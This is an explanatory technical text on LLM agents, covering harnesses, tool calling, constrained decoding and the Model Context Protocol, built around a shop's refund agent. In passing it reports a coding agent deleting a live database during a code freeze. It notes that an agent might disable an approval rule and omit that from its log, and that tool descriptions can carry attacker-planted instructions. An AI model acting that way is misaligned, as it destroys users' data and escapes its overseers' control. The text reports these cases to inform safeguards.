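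Now suppose that at step 2 the decoder draws a different token and the model opens the policy on unwanted goods, under which the shop refunds an item once it comes back undamaged. At step 3, the model looks for a returned parcel and finds none. At step 4 it creates a return label, and at step 5 it tells the customer that the shop will pay when the lamp arrives in perfect condition. The lamp's base is cracked, so the customer can never meet that condition. All the software worked correctly, and steps 3 to 5 were reasonable given the policy in the context. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from a forum of UK regulators, warns that people may find it difficult to contest an agent's decision to deny a refund. To contest this one, the customer would have to guess that the agent had read the wrong page.

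The two runs had the same context up to step 2 and different contexts from then on. *GraphACM* (2026), which proposes a way to compare repeated runs, points out that once an agent's runs diverge, it no longer chooses its actions under the same conditions in each. A model can recover, for instance by opening the right policy at step 3 because the one it opened before doesn't mention damage. But recovery is another sampled choice and takes an extra step.

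How often runs split this early depends on the model. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran ReAct-style agents on a set of HotpotQA questions, ten times each. The runs first diverged at step 2 on 50.5% of the questions with Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, and on 4–6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agents had only three tools and a fixed set of documents, so a support desk with more options could produce different rates.

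### What the harness adds

The software around the model, which runs the loop, is the harness. Zhu and Cai describe an agent as a configured system with four parts:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority. In the refund example, E includes the order database and the payment service. U is the shop, not the customer, because the shop gave the agent the power to pay. According to Zhu and Cai, a harness must at least define the instructions, the available actions, the format of results, a policy for the limited context and a stopping rule. The six-line loop has nearly all of these but cannot handle a history that outgrows the context.

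Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components:

- orchestration and planning, including when to stop
- context and memory
- the interfaces to tools
- standing instructions and procedures
- sandboxing, which limits the files, networks and programs that the agent's code can reach
- permissions
- checks on the output, and logs
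- management of the run, such as retries and timeouts

They based the list mostly on evidence about coding agents and regard its use elsewhere as a hypothesis, though it fits the support desk well enough.

An agent's memory is mostly text that the harness saves and later puts back into the model's context. If the customer writes again in a week, the model's parameters will contain nothing from the first conversation, but the harness can retrieve a note such as "refunded €60 on March 24, lamp, order B208" and add it to the new context. Without the note, the agent might issue the refund twice, unless the payment software blocks the second one.

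Context trimming is necessary because even large contexts fill up. Suppose a model accepts 200,000 tokens. If instructions take 5,000, tool descriptions 15,000, saved notes 5,000 and space for the model's output 25,000, that leaves 150,000 for the history, enough for 100 steps at 1,500 tokens each. As that space runs out, the harness can delete the oldest results or replace them with a summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts its history automatically as it nears the limit. Both methods can lose important details. If a summary of the refund case includes the parcel's arrival but not the date, the model has to look up the date again to check the 14-day rule.

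Limits on steps, time and money stop an agent that would otherwise continue indefinitely. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit. Manual review confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects, though the scanner may have missed others. In one case, the program asked the model for a plan until it received a valid one, with no cap on attempts, so a model that kept writing malformed plans would have kept adding charges. A limit can also be too tight. With a maximum of four steps, the agent in the refund example would pay the customer and then stop before sending the message.

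A permission system sorts an agent's individual actions into those it may take automatically, those that need a person's approval and those it may never take. The shop might allow refunds up to €100 automatically, so the €60 refund goes through, while a €600 refund waits for an employee. The harness has to enforce this rule in software. An instruction such as "never refund more than €100" makes large refunds less likely but cannot block them, because the model's next action is still drawn from a probability distribution. Sandboxing doesn't replace permissions either, because, as Gertler and colleagues point out, a properly isolated program can still do unauthorized damage inside the area it is allowed to reach. For example, a support agent confined to the order database could delete an order there.

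The same model can score several times higher in one harness than in another, so a model's name is not enough to identify an agent. Gertler and colleagues propose that every harness come with a record of what its developer released, which parts may change, how it was configured when a run began, what changed during the run and how it ended. Some coding agents can edit their own tools and settings during a run. An agent that can turn off an approval rule might also be able to leave that change out of the record, so the researchers propose keeping the record outside the agent's control. To repeat a disputed decision, the support desk would also need to log the exact configuration of the harness.

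### Workflow or agent

A developer could automate the same refund and give the model much less freedom. The program always looks up the order, the damage policy and the delivery record, in that sequence. It then uses the model only to judge whether the message describes damage on arrival. If the model's output is yes and the dates fit, the program pays the refund. The model can still misread the message, but it can't open the wrong policy, because a programmer chose the policy in advance.

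Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, calls such a program a workflow. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent the model directs its own process and use of tools. The guide advises developers to start with the simplest solution that works. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems with an unpredictable number of steps, but warns that agents cost more and can compound their errors. It also names customer support as a promising use for agents. By this advice, a shop should probably use a workflow if its damage claims all resemble the one for the lamp. It has a better case for an agent if customers raise several problems in the same message.

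Hacker and Holweg distinguish workflows from agents differently. A workflow executes its steps only once a user prompts it, whereas an agent executes them "without specific permission or instigation". They give the example of a custom GPT that searches documents when a user needs it, which is a workflow, and a system that monitors a customer account and sends marketing messages on its own, which is an agent. They also say that agents act on their own initiative after an initial prompt, so their test more plausibly means that an agent does not need permission for each step. The refund agent meets that test, although a literal reading would make it a workflow because it starts only when a customer writes.

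A harder case is a program that goes through the shop's late parcels at 2 a.m. every night. For each parcel, it gives a model the order details and has it choose an apology, a €5 voucher or a referral to an employee. The program carries out the choice and moves on to the next parcel.

| Test | Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Does the model direct the process? | No, it makes one choice at a fixed point | Workflow |
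| Hacker and Holweg | Do the steps run without a user's prompt or permission? | Yes, a timer starts them and nobody approves them | Agent |

Anthropic's guide calls this design routing. A model sorts each case into one of several paths that a developer has laid out. If the program instead returned the result of each action to the model and let it choose again, it would count as an agent under both tests. Real products often mix the two designs, as *Workflow vs. Agent* observes, so asking whether the developer or the model chooses each step can be more informative than labeling a whole product.

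Hacker and Holweg's test identifies systems that act while no one is watching, which is important for oversight. Anthropic's test better describes the technical difference between a model and an agent, because a timer can start a simple script as easily as an agent. Whether the model chooses the steps also determines how much a developer can check in advance. The late-parcel program has three possible paths, and a tester can try them all in an afternoon. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion possible sequences of tools, not counting the different orders, amounts and messages it could put in each request.

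## Tool calls: how generated text became executable instructions, 2023 to 2026

An action loop works only if software can turn the model's text into a command. Agents in 2022 and early 2023 often failed at this step. In a typical ReAct-style agent, the model had to write the name of a tool after the label "Action:" and the tool's input, such as a search term, after "Action Input:". A short program looked for these labels. If the model left one out, the program had nothing to execute.

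*Handle parsing errors*, a page in the manual for the agent-building toolkit LangChain, reproduces such a failure. A user asks for Leonardo DiCaprio's middle name in a message designed to trip the model up. The model writes that it should search for "Leo DiCaprio" on Wikipedia and supplies the search term, but omits the "Action:" line. A human reader would know what to do next, but the program stops with an error. The usual fix was to add the error message to the context and run the model again. This works at once in one of the page's examples, but in another, with a different error message, the agent opens the same Wikipedia article four times before answering. LangChain now recommends tool calling over parsing free text where possible.

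### From Toolformer to function calling

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to write its calls in a fixed format. The team at Meta started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and ordinary text from the web. Given a few examples, the model inserted possible calls into the text, and software executed them. The researchers kept a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

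L⁺ is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the words that follow, when it has both the call and the result. L⁻ is the lower of its losses with the call alone and with no call at all. The team kept a call only if L⁺ was lower than L⁻ by at least the threshold τ, meaning that the result made the next words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with those calls included.

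Toolformer writes Calculator(400 / 1400) to finish a sentence about 400 of 1,400 people passing a test. Software pauses text generation, runs the calculator and inserts 0.29, and the model continues with "29%". On three tests of factual knowledge, Toolformer beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5.2 to 18.6 percentage points, and also beat the far larger GPT-3. But it could use only the five tools it had been trained to use.

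Function calling removed that restriction in June 2023. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to detect when a message required a function and to write the call in JSON, a standard text format made of named fields and values. Developers describe each function in the request they send to the model, including a schema that defines the fields and types a call must have. The model can therefore use functions that did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

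### One refund request, step by step

In the lamp example, the agent refunds €60 on order B208 after checking the order, the policy and the delivery record. The shop's developer might define the refund tool like this:

```
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pays money back to the customer.
                  Check the order and the refund policy first.",
  "strict": true,
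  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id":   {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]\\d{3}$"},
      "amount_eur": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 1000},
      "reason":     {"type": "string",
                     "enum": ["damaged", "late delivery", "other"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_eur", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
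  }
}
```

The pattern means a capital letter followed by three digits, and "enum" lists the only permitted reasons. The refund then takes five steps:

1. The harness adds the tool's name, description and schema to the context. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide, suggests starting with fewer than 20 functions for higher accuracy.
2. The model writes a request: `{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "B208", "amount_eur": 60, "reason": "damaged"}}`
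3. Software reads the JSON and checks the name against the list of tools and the arguments against the schema.
4. A function in the shop's own code runs with these three values and tells the payment service to return €60.
5. The harness adds the result to the context as text, for example `{"status": "accepted"}`, with an identifier that links it to the request, and the loop continues.

By default, OpenAI lets the model decide at step 2 whether to call a function, but a developer can require a call, forbid one or force a particular function.

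### How constrained decoding works

At first, nothing forced the model to follow the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that the GPT-4 version of June 2023 matched complex schemas less than 40% of the time. A newer model trained on such schemas matched them 93% of the time. OpenAI reached 100% by adding constrained decoding, which allows only tokens that fit the schema.

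Software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text is valid. After every token, it works out which tokens could come next without breaking the rules. An opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object, for instance, but not halfway through the name of a field. If V is the set of valid tokens, the new probability of a token i is

p′_i = p_i / Σ_{j∈V} p_j if i is in V, and 0 otherwise

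Constrained decoding sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Schick and colleagues had used a simpler version to switch off Toolformer's tools for comparison, setting the probability of just the token that opens a call to zero.

Suppose the model has written the field name "amount_eur" and must now supply a value. For simplicity, each number here is a single token.

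| Next token | Probability before | Valid? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.09 | Yes | 0.12 |
| 600 | 0.06 | Yes | 0.08 |
| A quotation mark, which would start a piece of text | 0.20 | No | 0 |
| € | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The probabilities of the valid tokens add up to 0.75, so the software divides each of them by 0.75. The chance of a malformed request falls from 25% to zero. The chance of a well-formed request for the wrong amount rises from 15% to 20%, because the division also increases the probabilities of valid but wrong numbers.

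Discarding malformed requests and sampling again would give the same result here, but the two methods can differ when a value takes several tokens. Suppose a customer wants a refund because the shop took a week to reply to an email. The permitted reasons include "late delivery" but not "late reply", so the correct value is "other". The model starts with "late" 90% of the time and "other" 10%. After "late", it would continue with "reply" 90% of the time and "delivery" 10%. Constrained decoding blocks "reply" only after the model has chosen "late", so 90% of requests give the false reason "late delivery". Discarding and resampling would lower this to 47% (0.09 out of 0.19). *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) cites research on such "locally valid yet semantically incorrect" outputs.

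### Schema compliance in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now offer constrained decoding for tool calls. Anthropic promises that *Strict tool use* will produce a valid tool name and correctly typed arguments, so a booking tool that needs a number of passengers gets 2 and never "two". OpenAI makes a similar promise for *Structured Outputs*. Both companies make exceptions for when the model refuses a request for safety reasons and when the output hits its length limit before it is complete.

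OpenAI can enforce the minimum and maximum in the refund schema, so the model can't request €5,000, but Anthropic's service does not support numerical limits, according to its *Structured outputs*. Anthropic's helper software can move the limit into the field's description, where the model may ignore it, and some versions check the response afterwards. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee capitalization, so "late delivery" might come back as "late Delivery". It allows at most 20 strict tools per request, so if an agent has more, calls to the rest can still break their schemas.

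Chavan tested five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. Without constraints, one model matched the schema on every task and the other four matched it on 11 or 13. With constraints, all five matched it every time. The constraints fully solved a receipt task in which two models had written prices as text instead of numbers. They did not help the smallest model on a task that needed a web search and an email, because it requested only the search and the schema allowed a single call. Another model requested both and got full marks, although the body of its email just listed the numbers 1 to 5.

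Larger models also follow a format more reliably than they fill it with correct values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into JSON. The top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, followed the schema 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the values exactly right. The scoring was strict enough to mark "United States" wrong where the expected value was "American", and the researchers turned reasoning off where they could. They also work for a company with its own model in the ranking. But even with credit for partial matches, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%, still well below its score for following the schema. The benchmark covers extraction rather than tool calls, but an agent does much the same thing when it copies an amount from an order record into a refund request.

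Researchers disagree about whether constraints make the content worse. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that they consistently improved results when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), however, the first-attempt accuracy of the large model Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. This looks like an extreme case, because the study's averages across all models for user, order and company records changed by only two to three points, and not always downwards. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) plausibly attributes such differences to the combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validation software. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *OpenAI structured outputs*, described failures under constraints as "rarer but more catastrophic". A confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid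 output.

### A valid call can still be wrong

With these exceptions, a developer can rely on a refund request to name a real tool, to contain the required fields and no others, and to use the right types and permitted values. None of this makes it the right tool, the right customer or the right amount. The refund schema allows 26,000 order numbers, 1,000 amounts and three reasons, which makes 78 million possible requests. Only one of them is right for the cracked lamp. Here is one of the others:

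`{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "B280", "amount_eur": 60, "reason": "damaged"}}`

The model has swapped two digits, and B280 is another customer's order for a €75 rug. The order number fits the pattern, the amount is within the limits and the reason is on the list. The payment software might also check that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it yet and that the refund is no larger than the price. The request passes those checks too, so the customer who bought the rug receives €60.

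A developer can prevent this error by following OpenAI's advice not to make the model fill in arguments that the software already knows. In OpenAI's example, the user has already picked an order from a menu, so the tool should be submit_refund(), with no parameters, and code should supply the order number. For the lamp, code could also look up the amount. The model would then decide only whether to issue the refund, though it could still decide wrongly, for instance by refunding a customer who dropped the lamp.

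### Is execution deterministic?

Hacker and Holweg call the component that carries out the model's proposals "generally deterministic". How deterministic it is depends on the tool, and the five tools that Schick and colleagues gave Toolformer in 2023 already varied widely in this respect.

| Tool | What happens if the same call runs again |
|---|---|
| Calculator | The result is always the same |
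| Calendar | The result changes with the date |
| Wikipedia search | The result stays the same as long as the stored copy of Wikipedia does |
| Question answering | A second language model produces the answer |
| Translation | A second language model produces the translation |

If a tool relies on a second model that samples its output, the tool is as stochastic as the agent that calls it. A live web search is also less predictable than Toolformer's search of a stored copy of Wikipedia.

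The refund tool is deterministic, but the first refund changes the state of the account. If the agent sends the request again, the payment service might reject it or pay a second time. For example, if the connection fails after the service pays the €60 but before its confirmation arrives, the harness records a timeout. Trying again is then safe only if the service can recognize the repeat, perhaps because it carries the same unique number as the original request. Hacker and Holweg's description therefore fits the software that passes requests along and many database operations, but it may not fit every tool.

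### Tools that read and tools that change something

A deterministic tool can still do damage, and how much depends largely on whether it changes anything and whether anyone can undo the change.

| Action | What it changes | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Create a return label | A record in the shop's system | Yes, by cancelling the label |
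| Issue a refund | The customer's bank balance | Only if the customer pays it back |
| Send a message | What the customer has been told | No, though it can send a correction |

Tools that only read are safer, but they still carry some risk. A search can disclose a customer's details to an outside company, and the text it returns may contain instructions that the model follows. OpenAI acknowledged the second risk when it launched function calling. It also advised developers to ask users for confirmation before an agent sends an email, posts online or makes a purchase.

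Whether a change can be undone depends on the environment as well as the tool. Someone who deletes a database can restore it if there is a recent backup. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. Empty inputs had confused the agent, which had access to the database.

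A tool's name and schema do not always show whether it reads data or changes it. One of OpenAI's examples in 2023 was a function called sql_query, whose only argument is text containing a database command. The schema accepts both a SELECT command, which reads records, and a DELETE command, which erases them.

### Agents that write code or operate a screen

With sql_query, the model writes a small program inside a text field. Many agents now have much broader tools of this kind. OpenAI's technical reference lists a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, and computer calls, which let the model operate a screen. OpenAI's guide *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes how a model can write a program that calls other tools. If that program contains a loop, one output from the model could refund every late parcel of the month. The guide advises developers to confine such programs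 to a specific stage of the work and to name the tools they may use.

Screen control leaves the set of possible actions largely open. The model receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates. A schema can require both coordinates to be whole numbers within the screen, but on a display of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, about two million points meet that condition, and a click on "Confirm" has the same form as a click on "Cancel". If a banner loads after the software takes the screenshot, the page can shift, and the click may land on a different button from the one the model chose.

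A grammar can likewise prevent syntax errors in a program, but it cannot keep the program from deleting the wrong file. For a narrow tool such as issue_refund, the developer decides in advance what the agent can do by writing the function and its schema. With a programming language or a browser, the limits come from the permissions of the agent's account. An agent whose browser is logged in to the shop's payment service could issue a refund there without calling issue_refund, bypassing the checks in that tool's schema.

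## The Model Context Protocol, November 2024 to July 2026

The refund tool in the lamp example works only inside the shop's own agent, because the shop's developer wrote its schema and code for that one program. If employees also want to issue refunds from ChatGPT, or if the agent needs a courier's tracking system, a developer has to write another connector. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for such connections. Anthropic engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it, and the company released it in November 2024. An application uses MCP to find tools that other people have built and to send them the requests that the model writes through function calling.

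### M × N connectors

Suppose M AI applications need to use N outside services. Without a shared standard, developers have to write a connector for every pair, or M × N in total. With MCP, each application has to support the protocol once and each service needs one server, which makes M + N. For five applications and eight services, that is 13 pieces of software instead of 40. The saving is

M × N − (M + N) = (M − 1)(N − 1) − 1

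With only one application, the formula gives −1, so a shop with a single agent and its own tools may as well use ordinary function calling. The benefit comes from reuse, as when a courier publishes one server that every shop's agent can use, whichever company's model the agent runs on.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application, which here means the support agent's harness. For each outside service, the host creates a client, a component that communicates with exactly one server. The server is a program that provides access to the service, and it can run on the same computer or across the internet. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, servers offer tools, resources and prompts:

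- Tools are functions that the model can call, such as one that tracks a parcel.
- Resources are data that the application can load into the context, such as the courier's terms of delivery.
- Prompts are reusable templates, such as instructions for handling a lost-parcel claim, with a blank for the order number.

The full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only the information it needs. The courier's server therefore gets an order number but not the customer's complaint, unless the model copies the complaint into one of the arguments.

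### One exchange, field by field

The client first sends a request with the method `tools/list`. The courier's server returns an entry for each of its tools, for example:

```
{
  "name": "track_parcel",
  "description": "Gets the delivery date and courier's notes for an order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["order_id"]
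  }
}
```

The host puts this entry in the context. The model, working on the complaint about the cracked lamp, outputs a call to track_parcel with the order number B208, and the client sends it to the server:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "track_parcel",
    "arguments": {"order_id": "B208"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
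      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
          {"name": "shop-agent", "version": "1.0"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| jsonrpc | The version of JSON-RPC, an older standard for requests between programs | Client |
| id | A number that the server repeats in its reply, so that the client can match the two | Client |
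| method | The kind of request, here a tool call | Client |
| name | The tool | Model |
| arguments | The values for the tool's schema | Model |
| _meta | The protocol version, the client's name and the optional features it supports | Client |

The server looks up the parcel and replies:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{"type": "text",
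                 "text": "Delivered March 20. Box dented."}],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds the text to the context, and the action loop continues. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* page (2026) divides failed calls into protocol errors, such as a request for a tool that doesn't exist, and execution errors, such as a travel date in the past. Hosts should pass execution errors to the model, with an explanation in plain language, so that it can try again with different arguments. They may pass on protocol errors too, but the model is less likely to be able to fix those.

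### Where the model's choice begins

The model has to pick a tool from the list before one can be called, and MCP has no rule for how it should choose. The protocol's designers describe tools as "model-controlled". The software uses a tool's name to find the right function and its schema to check the arguments, but it never executes the description, which is written in ordinary language and affects the outcome only as part of the text from which the model computes its probabilities.

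Suppose two couriers' servers each offer a tracking tool, and the model gives the two tools equal scores. One courier then rewrites its tool's description, which raises that tool's score by 1. At temperature 1, the model is now 2.7 times as likely to pick that tool as the other, although the code and schemas have not changed. Anthropic's guide *Writing effective tools for agents* therefore advises developers to build prototypes of their tools and evaluate them by having agents use them. A description can also be false or contain instructions planted by an attacker. The specification requires clients to distrust a server's annotations, which are optional notes about a tool's behavior, unless they trust the server.

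MCP also doesn't specify how much of this text the model receives. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) found that existing applications put full schemas and results in the context, taking up space needed for the user's request and the model's reasoning. At 300 tokens per tool, 50 tools would take up 15,000 tokens before the agent starts work. Connecting more servers can therefore make an agent worse. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) tested six commercial models with 30 sets of MCP tools and reported that automated access to them lowered accuracy by 9.5% on average across three categories of task. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

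MCP also leaves human approval mostly to the host. Under the specification, there "should" always be a person who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so a host can comply with MCP and still run every call automatically.

### From sessions to self-contained requests

Anthropic designed MCP for a single application, such as its Claude desktop program, communicating with a server on the same computer. In the first version of the specification, dated November 5, 2024, each client opened a "stateful session" with its server (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The two programs exchanged their versions and capabilities once at the start and stored them until the connection ended. Revisions in March, June and November 2025 kept the session.

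The design caused trouble once companies began to run servers over the internet. A busy service runs several copies of its server and spreads requests among them. Under the November 2025 rules, the copy that opened a session could issue an identifier, which the client attached to every later request. Other copies would not recognize it unless they shared records. If a service with two copies assigned requests at random, five follow-up requests would all reach the right copy only about 3% of the time. Companies had to add special routing or shared storage, as Jaiswal (2026) explains in the migration guide *MCP 2026-07-28*.

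Developers also disagreed on what a session was. Alexander (2026) reports in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions, that ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, and web applications typically opened one per page load. A server that stored a shopping cart in the session might therefore lose it before the next call, or share it among all the conversations in a window. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, warns that when conversations share a session, instructions from one can influence another.

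The fifth version, dated July 28, 2026, removed the opening exchange and the session. MCP is now stateless, meaning a server can process each request without remembering earlier ones. Every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, as in the message about the lamp. The project's list of changes also recommends, but does not require, that clients identify themselves (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients choose the name they give, and any program could write "shop-agent", so a server that needs proof of identity has to rely on the authorization attached to the request.

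### Headers, cached lists and questions during a call

The new version also requires requests over the internet to repeat some information in HTTP headers, short lines that precede the body of a web message. For a refund, one header gives the kind of request and another gives the tool:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
```

Many companies route MCP traffic through a gateway, a program that inspects requests before they reach a server. A gateway can now see from two headers that an agent is calling issue_refund, and block the call without reading the JSON. A client could try to get past the gateway by putting track_parcel in the header and issue_refund in the body, so the server must compare the two and reject the request if they differ. A server can also mark certain arguments to be copied into headers. If a shop marks the refund amount, the gateway can see whether a refund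 is for €60 or €600.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement says that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". But the proposal behind the headers forbids servers and gateways from treating argument values copied into them as trusted input for security decisions, because a language model or a malicious client may have influenced those values. In practice, a gateway can use headers to reject a request, but the server must still check for itself whether the caller has permission.

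Tool lists became easier to store. Each list now comes with a label that shows whether different users can share it, and with the time in milliseconds for which a client may reuse it. The specification's example is 300,000, or five minutes. Previously, a list could differ between sessions, so every helper agent had to fetch its own. Ten helpers using six servers made 60 requests, whereas six would now be enough. A server can still vary the list by permission, for instance by showing issue_refund only to agents allowed to make payments.

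Servers should also return tools in a fixed order. The stated reasons are cost and speed, since a model provider can reuse earlier computation when the start of the context is unchanged. A fixed order also removes one source of variation, because reordering the list changes the model's input and can change the probabilities of its next action.

Sometimes a tool needs an answer from a person before it can finish. The refund server might return the result type `input_required` with the question "Refund €60 on order B208?" The host shows the question to an employee, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The client also sends back a block of text called `requestState`, where the server can record its progress. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on the release candidate gives a sample message in which the question is whether to delete three files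 and the block decodes to a step number and the file names. The model doesn't write the call again, so the employee's answer applies to the same arguments the question was about.

### Authorization

Many early MCP servers ran on the user's own computer with no authorization, according to Jaiswal. Servers on the internet must identify who is sending requests, so MCP uses OAuth, a widely used standard in which a user approves access on the service's own login page and the client receives a token to send with its requests. The user's password never reaches the client. Usually, the login service (the authorization server) first gives the client a short code, which the client exchanges for the token.

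When an agent connects to many services, a dishonest service might trick the client into handing over a code that came from an honest one. Security researchers call this a mix-up attack. Under the July 2026 rules, an authorization server should include its own identity in the response that carries the code. If the response contains an identity, the client must compare it with the one it recorded earlier. Clients don't yet have to reject responses without an identity, but the maintainers expect a later version to require this. The client must also keep separate credentials for each authorization server.

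The release also begins to phase out clients' automatic registration with each new service. Clients will instead publish a document that describes them. An optional extension for large organizations lets administrators approve a server once for all employees.

### State that the model carries

Many tasks still need a server to remember something between calls. Suppose a customer wants to return two items together, and the shop's server keeps a draft of the return. In the old design, it could store the draft in the session, and the model could call add_item and then submit without naming the draft. In the new one, the server gives the draft a name, called a handle, and the model has to repeat it:

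```
create_return()                                  -> "ret_a1b2c3"
add_item(return_id="ret_a1b2c3", item="lamp")    -> 1 item
add_item(return_id="ret_a1b2c3", item="rug")     -> 2 items
submit(return_id="ret_a1b2c3")                   -> submitted
```

The protocol has no special field for handles, so the software treats this one as ordinary text. When a session held the draft, the client automatically attached the session's identifier to each message. Now the model generates the handle token by token, like any other argument, so part of the agent's bookkeeping has moved from the deterministic client to the stochastic model.

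The maintainers consider this an improvement. Alexander gives the example of several helper agents shopping for a single order, who should share a cart but each need their own browser. If they share a session, they interfere with one another's browsing, and if they use separate sessions, they get separate carts. With handles, the coordinating agent can give them all the same cart and let each open its own browser. A handle also stays in the saved conversation, so a user can close the application and continue the next day.

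Alexander acknowledges that the model may write a slightly wrong handle, and that the handle may disappear when the harness shortens a long history. On the first risk, the proposal says that current models already reproduce file paths, web addresses and similar identifiers reliably, but it gives no measurements. Even if a model copies a handle correctly 99.9% of the time, about 2% of runs with 20 such calls will contain a mistake, assuming errors are independent.

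A copying mistake is usually harmless if the handles are random. Six characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits allow about 2.2 billion handles. With 10,000 drafts open, a random wrong handle would match one of them about one time in 218,000. The rest of the time, the server returns an error, and the model can look up the right handle. Mistakes are much riskier with the shop's order numbers, as the mix-up between B208 and B280 showed, because only 26,000 are possible.

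Random handles don't prevent the model from copying a valid handle for the wrong thing. In *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, Madabhushi (2026) describes an agent that picks the wrong cart when a user has several open. The article recommends giving carts readable labels such as "Birthday gifts" and repeating the label in every reply, so that the user can see a mistake before paying. The server should also check that the cart belongs to the caller. On a support desk, however, the caller is the shop's agent, which may have access to every customer's draft. That check would then miss a mix-up between two customers unless the shop also ties each conversation to one customer.

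Madabhushi points out that sessions did not prevent such errors either. An agent could select the wrong environment in one call and act on it in the next, and two calls could interfere with each other. A call to checkout() with no arguments did not show which cart the user was about to pay for. With a handle, the model has to specify the right cart, but the cart appears in the call itself, so a person approving the purchase or reading the log can spot a mistake more easily.

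There is little evidence on how well models do this work. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write programs which make several changes at once, and that have to recover when a program fails halfway. It estimates that 24.6% of these partial failures led to a harmful recovery, such as making the same change twice. In a small pilot with 17 cases and one local model, the model labeled each operation so that software could recognize a repeat. The labels did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new label when it tried again. The model invented these labels, whereas with MCP it copies handles from a server.

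The result still matters for refunds. Under the new MCP rules, if the connection breaks before a reply arrives, the client must send the request again with a new `id`, so the payment service cannot use the `id` to recognize a repeated refund. It would be safer for the harness or the server to create a permanent identifier and attach it without involving the model. MCP already handles some state this way. The client returns `requestState` itself, and in Tasks, an optional extension for long-running work, the client keeps the handle and checks on progress.

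The removal of sessions in July 2026 was also a smaller change than it might seem. Alexander's proposal includes a survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, in which a language model classified the code. About 90% did not use the session identifier, and only 2.5% stored application data under it. Large services such as GitHub and Stripe already returned identifiers for the model to pass back in later calls, so the new version standardized a common practice.

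### Adoption and governance

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced its support the following month. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Under a policy adopted with the July 2026 release, the maintainers must normally wait at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it. They have declared sampling obsolete, a feature that let a server request text from the host's model. Servers that need a model are now meant to call one directly, so an agent may be using a tool that contains a second model without the host's involvement.

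In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits for building MCP clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year, and counted more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so download counts are a better guide to growth than to the number of users. Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, said that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service, which is a more direct sign of use.

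### What 177,000 tools do

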